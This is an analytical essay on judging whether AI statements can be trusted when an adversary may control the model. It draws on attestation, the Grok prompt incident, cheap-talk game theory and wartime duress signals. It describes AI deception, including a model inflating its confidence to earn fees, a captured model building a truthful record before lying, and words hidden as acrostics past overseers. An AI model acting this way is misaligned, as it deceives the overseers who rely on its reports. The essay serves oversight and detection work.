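Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever has physical access to the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers compromised protected data by tapping the connection to a server's memory. AMD said it planned no fix because its design does not cover physical attacks. A developer can physically secure its own servers, but a thief who owns the machine has physical access to it, so an overseer should be much more sceptical of the thief's attestation.

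### What instructions the model had

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent several hours telling users about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them, then added a monologue about the farmers. According to SpaceDaily, when one user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its "creators at xAI" had told it to bring up "white genocide".

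xAI then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

If xAI's account is accurate, Grok was right that it had an instruction but wrong, or at least misleading, about who had issued it. A model receives its system prompt as text, which doesn't show who typed it or whether they had permission. Grok's statement that the instruction existed was weak evidence by itself, because a model that keeps returning to a subject may invent an instruction to explain why. xAI's admission that the instruction existed is much better evidence. Its claim that the change was unauthorised deserves more caution, since it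 clears the company's management, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, IT-Online reports. This lets outsiders read the prompts the company says it uses, but it can't show them what a running copy of Grok has received. For that, an overseer needs the full record of the input, including the system prompt, earlier turns, any documents the model read and any prefill. A developer can look for these in its own logs. If its server runs inside trusted hardware, the software can also put a hash of the whole input into the signed evidence alongside the answer.

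Guan's signatures let a customer detect a system prompt that a reseller has added to their request. The developer signs a hash of the request it received, and if the reseller changed the request, that hash will not match the one the customer sent. The signatures do not reveal a hidden prompt that the developer, or an intruder in its systems, adds after the request arrives.

If nobody can produce a record, the overseer can put the question shown in the transcript to a trusted copy many times with no other instructions. If the copy never makes the accusation, the original probably had different weights or received input missing from the transcript. A prefill is hard to spot in a transcript because it looks like the rest of the answer, but someone with the weights can calculate how likely the model was to write each word. An opening that the model would almost never write, followed by an ordinary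 continuation, suggests that someone else wrote the opening. *API-TAIL* scores whole answers in a similar way, so an overseer would first have to measure the method's error rate on known prefills.

### Edited answers and answers picked from many

Signatures are good at detecting edits, since changing one word invalidates them. Many services send an answer in small pieces, and Guan's scheme links the hashes of the pieces so that a reader can tell if one is missing. This would keep an adversary from removing the sentence in which a model retracts its confession and presenting the rest as the complete answer.

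An investigator can also use a trusted copy of the model to check an unsigned answer, given the full input and the random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices. *DiFR* (2025) runs the trusted copy with the same seed and compares the words it would have chosen with those in the answer. Small numerical differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but fixing the seed makes it hard to substitute a different model or edit the answer without being detected.

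None of this stops an adversary from generating thousands of genuine answers and publishing the best one. At the earlier rate of one accusation in 1,000 answers, 5,000 answers give about a 99% chance of at least one accusation. If each answer costs a hundredth of a cent, that comes to 50 cents. Even for an accusation that the model makes once in a million answers, a 99% chance would cost only about $460.

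The next table extends the earlier example of the thief. The thief's copy makes the accusation in 1 of every 100 answers if the accusation is true, and in 1 of every 1,000 if it is false.

| Number of tries | Chance of an accusation if the developer hid the test | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
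| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 |

Suppose an adversary asks a model the same question 5,000 times, using a different seed each time, and publishes only one answer. That answer could be word for word the same as one obtained on a single try, so an overseer needs to know how many times the question was asked and can't learn this from the answer. Signing each answer separately doesn't solve the problem, because the 4,999 discarded answers would have valid signatures too. Checking the seed doesn't solve it either if the adversary was free to try 5,000 of them. The overseer has to choose the seed, or make the other party commit to one before seeing the question.

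If the adversary used the developer's API, the developer's logs may contain the other attempts. There will be no such record for a stolen copy, so the overseer should assume the adversary made many attempts. The overseer can still measure how often a trusted copy gives the same answer. If 5,000 runs produce no accusation, the true rate for that wording of the question is probably below about 3 in 5,000 (the 95% upper limit), but the adversary may have tried hundreds of wordings. If the trusted copy makes the accusation in 400 of 1,000 runs, the post can be explained without assuming that the adversary picked a rare answer from many attempts, and the overseer can investigate why the model makes the accusation so often.

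A selection of AI statements can be misleading even when no adversary chose it. Li collected 226,938 posts from two weeks of Moltbook, and the ones that reached the news were among the strangest. Even if agents had written every post without human help, the ones in the news would have been a poor guide to what agents usually write.

### Why a genuine statement may not be a free one

Authentication identifies the speaker but doesn't show whether the speaker was acting freely. Captured radio operators, for example, could send their captors' messages in genuine codes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes the same point about hardware attestation, which "proves code identity, not benignity". If an intruder fine-tunes a model before the developer records the hash of its weights, every later check against that hash will confirm that the altered model is the official one. Finding the alteration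 would require comparing the model with a trusted copy from before the intrusion.

According to xAI, the remarks about South Africa in the Grok incident came from the real Grok on its official account, not from a stolen model or an impostor. A signature from the company's servers would have been valid on every remark.

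## Asking who gains if the statement is believed

Even a valid signature can't rule out an adversary, so the overseer still has to estimate how likely an adversary would be to issue the statement (the value a in the likelihood-ratio formula). That depends mostly on what the adversary wants people to believe and do. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s: how far to trust a speaker who knows more than the listener and has a stake in the listener's decision.

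In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use that term for a message that the listener cannot check and that does the speaker no harm to send. They argue that such messages can still be informative, because the speaker usually cares what the listener does next. If a mistake by the listener would also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If her ability is low, the demanding job would exhaust her, so she gets a payoff of 0 from it and 1 from the undemanding job. She therefore tells the truth, and the company can believe her. Farrell and Rabin then change the 0 to a 2, perhaps because the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her work. Sally now claims high ability whether she has it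 or not, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

### When clean and altered models give the same answer

Suppose a developer suspects that somebody has altered a model it runs for customers. The overseer asks the model whether anyone has altered it, then decides whether to keep it running. The speaker is the model itself if it is clean. If it has been altered, the speaker is the adversary, here a spy who wants the model to stay in service and pass on customers' data. In the table, the first number in each cell is the speaker's payoff and the second is the overseer's.

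| | Keep the model running | Take it offline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Model altered by a spy | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |

Whether the model is clean or has been altered by the spy, its goal is to keep running, so it answers "I have not been altered." If the overseer thought there was a 50% chance of alteration before asking, the answer leaves it at 50%. At that probability, keeping the model running is worth 1 to the overseer on average and taking it offline is worth 1.5, so the overseer takes it offline. Better wording would not help a clean model, because the spy could train an altered one to use any phrase that worked.

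Now suppose the adversary is a competitor who damaged the model and wants the developer to withdraw it. The adversary's payoff from keeping the model running changes from 2 to −1, and everything else stays the same. The altered model now admits it was altered, and the clean model denies being altered. The overseer can believe both because the competitor and the overseer both want an altered model withdrawn, though for different reasons.

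Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "I have not been altered" is self-signalling if the only possible adversary is the competitor, but not if it is the spy.

An overseer who doesn't know which adversary to expect can still learn from the model's answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is clean, a 25% chance that the spy altered it and a 25% chance that the competitor did. A denial then comes from a clean model two times in three, which makes keeping it running the better choice (an average payoff of 1.33 against 1). An admission could only come from the competitor's altered model. That would no longer be true if a competitor could also use a system prompt to make a clean model confess, so an overseer who leaves a plausible adversary off the list can badly misjudge the answer.

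In another possible outcome, which game theorists call babbling, the listener ignores everything the speaker says. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listener is right to ignore them. Babbling is always logically possible, even when both sides want the truth to come out. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd in such cases, because people normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask questions like "Why would she want me to think that?" An overseer who ignores everything a suspect model says will also ignore admissions that no adversary had a reason to fake.

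### When the speaker only wants to exaggerate

Many speakers want to mislead the listener only slightly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The number of possible ranges depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

A standard version of their model, set out in Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey of experiments on cheap talk, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose an AI's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer wants an accurate estimate, but the vendor has trained the AI to aim for an estimate 0.1 too high. Exact ratings are useless, because if the overseer subtracted 0.1 from each one, the AI would add 0.2.

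Two broad ratings do work, one for reliability below 0.3 and one for reliability above it. The overseer's best estimates are the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If a model's reliability is exactly 0.3, the vendor would like the overseer to believe 0.4. Both estimates are 0.25 away from that, so the vendor gains nothing by choosing one rating over the other. The vendor prefers the low rating for any less reliable model and the high rating for any more reliable one. If the vendor wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even two ratings would fail. An overseer may therefore be able to trust a mildly biased source's broad rating, such as "fairly reliable", but should ignore a precise figure, such as "87% reliable".

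Language models exaggerate when they have something to gain. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, had a model play an agent that earned a fee for every task a user gave it, even if it failed. They told the model its true chance of success and let it report high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

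At these rates, a report of high confidence raises the odds that the model can do the task by a factor of only about 1.8. A report of low confidence lowers them by a factor of about 26, because the model rarely reported low confidence on tasks it could do. The fee described in the model's instructions was enough to distort its reports, even though nobody had stolen or retrained it.

Knowing about the distortion helps only partly. Arghal and colleagues calculated that it made trusting users lose 68% of what they would have gained from an honest agent. Even for a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed, 71% of that loss would have remained, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover it.

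### Telling the truth until a lie is worth more

A model's earlier correct answers may lead an overseer to trust it even if it is hostile. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does. Speakers build a reputation by giving consistently accurate information, and a hostile speaker can do the same in order to deceive the listener later.

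Suppose there is a 20% chance that an adversary controls a model, and that the model always tells the truth otherwise. The overseer asks it two questions, first about deleting an old log file and then about approving a software update. If the overseer acts on a lie, the adversary gains 1 on the first question or 10 on the second. After each answer, the overseer finds out whether it was true, and ignores the model once it has lied.

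An adversary gains 1 and then nothing if it lies about the log file, but gains 10 if it tells the truth about the log file and lies about the update, so it will always answer the first question truthfully. The overseer therefore learns nothing from the correct answer, and the probability of control is still 20% when the question about the update arrives. If the overseer gains the stake by relying on a true answer and loses twice the stake by relying on a lie, relying on the second answer looks worthwhile (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4), but the overseer will lose 20 one time in five.

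If an overseer asked the important question first, the adversary would lie immediately, so a true answer would show that the model wasn't under the adversary's control. But an overseer can't sensibly risk a disaster to find this out. They can instead ask an important question whose answer they already know, although this works only if the adversary doesn't realise that they know it.

A more suspicious overseer forces the adversary to take more risks. If the probability of control starts at 40%, the overseer would lose 2 on average by relying on the second answer after an adversary's policy of always telling the truth first, so that policy would gain the adversary nothing. If the adversary always lied first, a true answer would prove that the AI was free, and the adversary would then do better to tell the truth. The stable solution is for the adversary to lie about the log file a quarter of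 the time. A true answer then lowers the probability of control from 40% to 33%, where the overseer does equally well by trusting or ignoring the second answer. If the overseer trusts it one time in ten, the adversary expects to gain 1 whether it lies or tells the truth about the log file.

Some adversaries will do more than give true answers to build a reputation. German counter-intelligence, for example, used captured agents' radios to send London false reports of sabotage. More trust can also make bluffing safer. In Arghal and colleagues' theoretical model, a user who trusts an agent tends to blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent can bluff more often.

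A captured model differs from Sobel's speaker in two important ways. Its good record reflects whoever controlled it at the time, so a model that answered truthfully for a year under its developer may have come under an adversary's control yesterday. The threat of losing a reputation also means little to a hoaxer with twenty forum accounts, who can abandon one and use another.

### When an adversary may have replaced the report

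Sometimes an overseer knows how an AI is supposed to report but not whether somebody has interfered with a particular report. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) describe a model of this problem that they first published in 2022. A sender announces how its reports will depend on the facts. With a certain probability, which they call the sender's credibility, the report follows that rule. Otherwise the sender looks at the facts and secretly chooses what to report. The receiver sees the report but can't tell whether the rule or the sender's secret choice produced it.

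Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested a game with the same structure. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins by guessing the ball's colour, while the sender wins whenever the receiver guesses red. Without a report, the receiver should guess blue and will be right two-thirds of the time.

If the announced rule always applies, the sender's best rule is to report every red ball and half the blue balls as red. A report of "red" is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough to make the receiver guess red, since the theory assumes that an undecided receiver does so. The sender wins two-thirds of the time.

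Now suppose the rule applies only 80% of the time, and in the other 20% the sender reports red whatever the colour. To keep "red" believable, the sender has to announce a more honest rule, which reports only three-eighths of blue balls as red. The overall share of blue balls reported as red is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8, which is still one half. If the rule applies only 50% of the time, the sender has to make it completely honest.

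At 49%, even a completely honest rule is not enough. Blue balls now produce a report of red 51% of the time, so a report of red is right only 49.5% of the time and the receiver always guesses blue. Lowering the guarantee by one percentage point cuts the sender's chance of winning from two-thirds to zero, while the receiver is still right two-thirds of the time.

The cliff in this example is at 50%, far from a perfect guarantee. Lipnowski and colleagues show that when credibility is slightly short of perfect, the sender usually keeps nearly all the benefit of persuasion. So if a developer can reduce the chance of interference to 1%, the remaining 1% usually won't make its reports worthless.

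Secret interference can even help the receiver if the sender can withhold evidence but not forge it. Suppose the sender can show the ball or stay silent, but can't misreport its colour. With a perfect guarantee, the sender would announce that it will stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones. When the sender stayed silent, the ball would be red half the time, and the receiver would guess red. Overall, the receiver would be right two-thirds of the time, no better than with no report.

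A sender who can secretly break this policy will show the ball if it is red and say nothing if it is blue. Silence therefore becomes stronger evidence that the ball is blue. With a 20% chance of interference, the receiver is right about 73% of the time. Once that chance exceeds one-third, silence can no longer persuade the receiver, so the sender has to show every red ball and the receiver is always right. The sender would have done better with a policy of silence, but can't be trusted to stick to it.

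Fréchette and colleagues ran the game with 384 students. To measure how informative the reports were, they calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. When senders could lie, the correlation rose from 0.00 with a 20% guarantee to 0.34 with a 100% guarantee. When senders could only withhold evidence, it fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Both changes were in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. When senders could lie and the guarantee was 20%, every receiver who clearly departed from the rational strategy was too trusting.

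Fréchette and colleagues note that the guarantee can also represent the chance that the sender isn't an opportunist. This resembles the chance that a model is free of an adversary's control, but the games differ from the AI case in three ways. In the games, one sender both announces the rule and secretly breaks it, always with the same goal, whereas a developer and an adversary usually want different things. The sender also knows the facts when interfering, while a hoaxer may not. And the receiver knows exactly how likely interference is, while an overseer has to guess.

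### What an adversary cannot afford to say

A signal can be convincing because it costs a liar more than a truthful speaker. In the theory that the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an able worker can prove their ability by getting an education that a less able worker would find too costly. Suppose being believed is worth $5 to any speaker. A signal that costs a truthful speaker $3 and a liar $8 lets a listener tell them apart, because the liar would lose $3 by sending it. If the signal cost both of them $3, both would gain by sending it, and the listener couldn't tell them apart.

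An adversary can easily make an AI sound fluent and distressed, and even "delete me if you doubt me" is an empty offer when it comes from a thief who has a backup. A statement's credibility depends on what the adversary may lose by having the AI make it, such as access, secrecy, money or time.

Suppose a model outputs, "Restore me from the trusted copy and change every access key." If the overseer complied, a spy who had altered the developer's running model would lose both the alteration and their access. A thief with a copy elsewhere would lose nothing, and a competitor might benefit from the hours of disruption. The statement is therefore good evidence that such a spy isn't behind it, but poor evidence against a thief or competitor. Requiring a refundable deposit would likewise work only against some adversaries, since it would deter a teenage hoaxer but not a government.

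A statement does the spy no harm until somebody acts on it. A spy may have the model offer to undergo an inspection, hoping to reassure the overseer enough to skip it. An overseer who hears such an offer should carry out the inspection.

A speaker who offers evidence the overseer can check may still mislead by leaving some out. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A competitor who gives the number and location of the report on a failed test makes the accusation checkable, but may leave out a later report of a successful repeat.

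The theory also gives a reason to be suspicious of silence. Suppose a developer has a certified test score from 1 to 5 and can show it or hide it. A developer with a 5 will show it. Anyone who hides their score must then have 4 or less, so a developer with a 4 will show it too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, so only developers with a 1 stay silent. Fréchette and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less suspicious of silence than this reasoning requires.

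Failing to provide evidence counts against a speaker only if they could have provided it. An overseer should be suspicious if a developer refuses to open its test records, but not if a model cannot name the relevant file. Even a model that no adversary controls usually has no access to its developer's files and would have to guess.

### Listing the possible controllers and their motives

An overseer can turn all this into a short procedure:

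1. List everyone who might have determined the statement, including the possibility that no adversary did, and give each a probability before reading it.
2. Write down what each of them wants people to believe, and what they would gain if people acted on it.
3. Estimate how likely each would be to issue this particular statement. A competitor with a strong motive might still prefer to call a journalist.
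4. Multiply each probability from step 1 by the matching one from step 3, then divide by the total of these products. This gives the probability that each of them was responsible.

The next table uses invented figures for three statements. The all-clear is "I have not been altered, and there is no need to inspect me." The appeal for help is "Criminals have stolen me. Send a login to this address so that I can escape." The denunciation is the forum post about the failed safety test. The last three columns show how likely each controller would be to issue each statement.

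| Controller | Goal | Probability beforehand | All-clear | Appeal for help | Denunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Whatever the developer trained into the model | 80% | 95% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Competitor | Drive customers away from the developer | 10% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Spy | Keep an altered model in service | 6% | 98% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fraudster | Get money or passwords | 4% | 30% | 50% | 5% |

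Step 4 gives these results:

| Controller | Before the statement | After the all-clear | After the appeal | After the denunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 80% | 91% | 3% | 20% |
| Competitor | 10% | 0.6% | 19% | 76% |
| Spy | 6% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Fraudster | 4% | 1.4% | 77% | 2.5% |

The all-clear lowers the total probability of control from 20% to 9%, but nearly all of that fall comes from the competitor, who never wanted to give an all-clear. The probability of a spy rises slightly, so an overseer who is mainly worried about a spy has learned nothing useful. Suppose the model had instead requested a comparison with the trusted copy. If a spy would risk that request only 20% of the time, and clean models made it as readily as they give an ordinary all-clear, the probability of a spy would fall to about 1.5%.

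The most revealing part of the appeal for help is its request for a login. A fraudster would want one, and a free model would hardly ever ask for one in this way. The list leaves out a thief who really is running a stolen copy, because such a thief would normally suppress the appeal. If the appeal arrived by a route the thief might not be watching, such as through a customer of a service that secretly uses the stolen model, the overseer should add that possibility and take it seriously. In either case, the overseer can look for signs of a theft through the company's own security team. This gives a fraudster nothing, because it doesn't require sending anything to the address in the message.

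The accusation probably came from the competitor, but it can still be true. Suppose the overseer initially gives it a 10% chance of being true, and a free model would make it with probability 0.11 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The weighted average of these probabilities is the 2% in the table. The accusation would have a likelihood ratio of 11 if the model were certainly free. Including the possible adversaries lowers the ratio to about 2.1, so the overseer's belief in the accusation rises from 10% to 19%.

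That result depends heavily on the guess about the competitor. If the competitor would issue such a post only 20% of the time, because a hoax might backfire, belief rises to 29%. An overseer should try a few plausible values, and should apply the same test to the developer's reply. A company would probably deny hiding a failed test whether or not it had hidden one, so the denial is very weak evidence until the company opens its records.

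## Reading captives' statements and signals agreed in advance

The probabilities in the last table were guesses, because nobody has a record of what captured models have said. Records do exist for captured people, whose statements governments have published for decades. In several cases, freed prisoners or opened archives later showed whether the statements were true and how the captors had got them.

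### Confessions to germ warfare in Korea

In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reports that China alleged 955 sorties over its north-east in about a month, and that the charges took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage for a month that spring. *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* (Leitenberg, 2019) reports that US officials repeatedly rejected the allegations in absolute terms.

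The accusers wanted American witnesses. *On 'modified human agents'* reports that 36 captured airmen publicly confessed. The best known was Frank Schwable, a Marine Corps colonel, whose sworn account of how he came to confess reached the United Nations (1953) after his release.

Chinese forces shot Schwable down in July 1952 and kept him in solitary confinement. He held out until the end of November, by then living in a lean-to three feet by seven, with frostbitten knuckles. The camp commander had told him he would never leave the valley, even after a peace, unless he "cleared" the problem. He then spent about three months rewriting his confession. His captors already had a schedule of imaginary raids, and his text had to fit it to back up other prisoners' confessions. When an officer rejected the time and place he gave for one raid, Schwable made up another that he could easily remember,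 and his captors accepted it. They had him add the names of senior officers. They also cut the type of bomb he had named, over his protest. He then copied out their typed version by hand and read it aloud for a sound recording and a film camera.

The 36 confessions were therefore not independent accounts. Any agreement among the airmen about dates, targets and units came from their shared editor. Schwable's handwriting, voice and face were genuine, and the officers' names were correct, though they were also public knowledge. An editor who can remove details, such as a bomb, can also remove any deliberate mistake that a prisoner includes as a warning.

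Outsiders in 1952 could learn from the confessions that the men were alive and that their captors badly wanted this story told. The accusers' own conduct was more informative. China and North Korea turned down repeated offers of an on-site investigation by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross, and they never claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germ weapons, despite alleging many sorties.

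The airmen's retractions were weak evidence too. Schwable acknowledged in his statement that a court-martial could use it against him, and an officer in that position would want to retract a true confession nearly as much as a false one. Each side kept citing the statements that supported its case. Washington sent ten returned airmen's statements to the UN in October 1953, and in December *Depositions of Nineteen Captured U.S. Airmen on Their Participation in Germ Warfare* (People's China, 1953) presented another batch of confessions as further confirmation.

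Better evidence came decades later from the accusers' own side. Leitenberg reports that Soviet Central Committee documents disclosed in 1998 showed that the charges were fraudulent. Wu Zhili, who had run the Chinese army's health division in Korea, called them a "false alarm" in a memoir. China and North Korea still maintain the charges.

### Signals that the captors missed

North Vietnam captured Jeremiah Denton, a US Navy pilot, in 1965 and put him in front of a Japanese television crew in May 1966. His captors wanted an American officer to condemn the war. Denton said that he supported his government's position, whatever it was. Meanwhile, he pretended that the lights hurt his eyes and blinked "torture" in Morse code. US naval intelligence read the message, which was its first confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing American prisoners.

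Nobody had agreed this signal with him beforehand, but it was still strong evidence. The word takes 15 blinks, and if each were equally likely to be long or short, the chance of producing it by accident would be 1 in 32,768. Even a viewer willing to accept any of a hundred words of that length would see one by accident only about once in 330 tries.

A model making a written statement can't signal by blinking, as a filmed captive can, and an adversary who publishes the statement can read and edit every character first. The model could still hide a word in the text, for instance by spelling "help" with the first letters of four successive words, but the same pattern can occur by chance. If all 26 letters were equally common as initials, a million words of ordinary output would contain "help" about twice. An overseer who searches long transcripts for hidden cries for help will therefore find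 some that are accidental.

In January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship, and wanted the crew to confess to spying inside its waters. The captain, Lloyd Bucher, signed a confession after his captors threatened to shoot his men. North Korea also released photographs meant to show that the crew were contented, but several of the men in them are holding up a middle finger, which they had told the guards was a Hawaiian good-luck sign. Americans who saw the pictures could tell that the contentment was staged. Then *Time* magazine explained the gesture, the North Koreans found out, and the guards beat the crew for days. Anyone who spots a covert signal should consider who else will read an explanation of it before publishing one.

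The 82 crew members came home that December after Major General Gilbert Woodward signed a document, written by the North Koreans, in which the United States admitted espionage and apologised. Just before signing, he read out a statement that the document contradicted the American position and that he would sign it "to free the crew and only to free the crew". North Korea had agreed to this beforehand, and still got a signature to show its own people.

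The United States would have signed whether or not the ship had strayed into North Korean waters, so the admission is almost no evidence either way. Only people who heard Woodward's statement knew this, and North Korea decided whether its own public heard it or saw only the signed page.

### Lauwers leaves out his check

A duress signal is a sign, agreed in advance, that a speaker gives or leaves out to show the receiver that somebody is forcing them. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain set up in 1940 to organise sabotage in occupied Europe, had each of its radio operators put a deliberate mistake, called a security check, into every message. A captured operator could send whatever the Germans wanted, which might keep him alive, and leave out the check so that London would know he was being forced.

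The Germans defeated this system in the Netherlands for about two years, in an operation they called North Pole, or *Englandspiel* ("England game"). According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, it began with Huub Lauwers, an operator who parachuted in with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, in November 1941. Lauwers's check was a misspelling at the 16th letter or a multiple of 16. The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942 with three coded messages still to send. Hermann Giskes, who ran counter-espionage for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, already knew a good deal about British codes from earlier arrests. Lauwers agreed to transmit, but falsely told the Germans that his check was writing "stip" or "step" for "stop".

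Lauwers sent the three messages he had prepared before his arrest, with the real security check in them. On 19 March he sent the first text the Germans had written and left out the check, which he had used correctly in 17 messages as a free man. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was then receiving SOE's messages, and it noticed and reported the omission. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed bad equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. London postponed sending an agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies, which Lauwers took as a sign that it had understood and was playing along. About a week later, an agent named Nol Baatsen parachuted in and the Germans captured him on landing.

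Lauwers then refused to continue, but he went back to the radio after Giskes promised him that the captured agents would live. He still half believed that London was deceiving the Germans. By his own account he tried blunter warnings, sending "cau" and "ght" in place of routine procedure signals and, in August, slipping "worked with Jerry" into the meaningless letters that padded each message. One clerk in Britain took down the letters, another decoded them, and the padding never reached the Dutch section. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so this part depends on Lauwers's word. The missing checks have better support, because a later head of the Dutch section confirmed in 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

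Each captured agent brought the Germans more codes, and often another radio. Han Jordaan gave up his code but withheld his security check, so the first message a German operator sent in his name lacked it. London replied by ordering him to teach another operator to use security checks and reminding him not to forget his own. Jordaan then more or less had to hand it over. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) quotes a message to one of the captured operators, from SOE files released that year, that reads "You ought to use your security checks".

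The French section did the same thing. An operator under German control left out his security check, and headquarters answered, "Why have you forgotten security check? Hereafter please include." Bross (1967) doesn't name the operator in *SOE In France* but reports that he complied from then on. He was probably Gilbert Norman, whose radio the Germans seized in Paris in June 1943. Once the operator included the check, it helped the Germans by reassuring London about messages they had written.

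By April 1943 they were running 18 radio channels to London. By the usual count they captured 54 agents, of whom 50 died. (The files that Lashmar and Staerck describe give slightly different totals, with 56 agents sent and eight survivors.)

### Marks notices that nobody makes mistakes

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, had to rescue messages that nobody could decode. Early in 1943 these made up 20% of the total, according to Rouse (1998), in *The lighter side of sabotage*. Operators worked in a hurry, with German direction-finding vans looking for them. Marks realised that he had never received a message from the Netherlands spoiled by a coding mistake. He concluded that the people encoding the Dutch messages were sitting comfortably at desks.

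A rough calculation supports him. Los Angeles Times' *British Code Master of WWII Is Haunted by Successes, Failures* explains that some messages were unreadable because of bad encoding and others because the Morse was garbled in transmission. Suppose that half of the unreadable messages were coding mistakes, so that a free operator spoiled one message in ten, while a German at a desk spoiled one in a hundred. A free operator would then have a 12% chance of sending 20 clean messages in a row and a German an 82% chance, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. For 50 messages the ratio is about 117, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 93%. This assumes that Dutch operators were as careless as the others.

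Marks then set a trap by sending the Netherlands a message so garbled that only a trained codebreaker could read it. A real agent would have asked London to repeat it, and nobody did. *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* (Malcher, 2021) quotes Marks telling an interviewer that there was "no other conceivable explanation" than capture. That is a little strong, as an agent might have missed the transmission or had no time to reply. In another test, he had London sign off with "HH", for *Heil Hitler*, as German operators did, and the operator at the other end immediately sent "HH" back.

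These tests worked because the Germans didn't know about them. They had put effort into the security checks, which they knew about, and none into making a believable number of mistakes. An overseer could look for similar slips in a model. If a trusted copy answers a question about its developer differently each time, and the suspect copy gives almost the same paragraph every time, somebody may have trained it to give that answer.

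Marks's superiors were unconvinced. The French section had more success in 1944, when it asked a suspect operator to speak to an officer in an aircraft over a short-range radio telephone. The Germans had to use one of their own men, and his English gave him away. London also sent its operators personal questions that the Germans probably could not answer. The Germans gathered five prisoners, gave them drink and promised them comfortable quarters, but all five refused to help.

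### The escapers whom Britain jailed

Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, two of the captured agents, escaped from a prison at Haaren in August 1943 and reached Switzerland in November. They reported that the Germans controlled the whole Dutch network. But soon after the escape, Giskes had already used one of his radio channels to tell London that the Gestapo had arrested both men, turned them and sent them to England as spies.

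SOE arrested them when they landed in February 1944. Ubbink contradicted himself on some details, and London had received a false warning that a man who had sheltered them was working for the Germans. In May they went to Brixton prison. They came out in mid-June, after the Normandy landings, and the head of SOE apologised to them.

Either the Germans controlled the network and the telegram was false, or the network was free, the telegram was true, and the escapers were German agents sent to make London abandon its best people. Both explanations fit everything that the two sides had said, so questioning the two men more closely could not settle the matter. Other evidence could have, and by then there was plenty. Messages had arrived without their security checks. The RAF was losing more than 10% of its aircraft on these flights, against a normal 1 to 3%. None of the agents who were supposed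 to come back and report had done so, and two successive leaders of the network were reported dead after London asked to see them.

An adversary with a captured model can copy Giskes by using the model to warn that the developer's trusted copy is a fake, or that an engineer is about to lie about a theft. An overseer who receives a warning about a witness should ask who would have sent it if the witness were honest.

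### What a missing check was worth

Blizard's first reaction was defensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an operator is in German hands. A captured operator has an 80% chance of leaving out the check, and one who leaves it out keeps doing so. A free operator's check is missing from 15% of messages, because of interference or forgetfulness.

| Messages in a row without the check | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capture |
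|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 36 | 80% |
| 3 | 237 | 96% |

After one missing check, the operator is still more likely to be free than captured, but after three, capture is almost certain. TracesOfWar reports that SOE looked into each missing check separately and kept no count over time. An office that works this way would put the chance of capture at 37% each time and conclude that the cause was probably interference, and none of these conclusions would be obviously wrong.

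The figures in the table depend on a free operator's lapses being independent, which they may not be. If 5% of free operators never learned to use the check, three omissions would raise the probability of capture to only about 63%. This explanation does not apply to Lauwers, who had used the check correctly 17 times.

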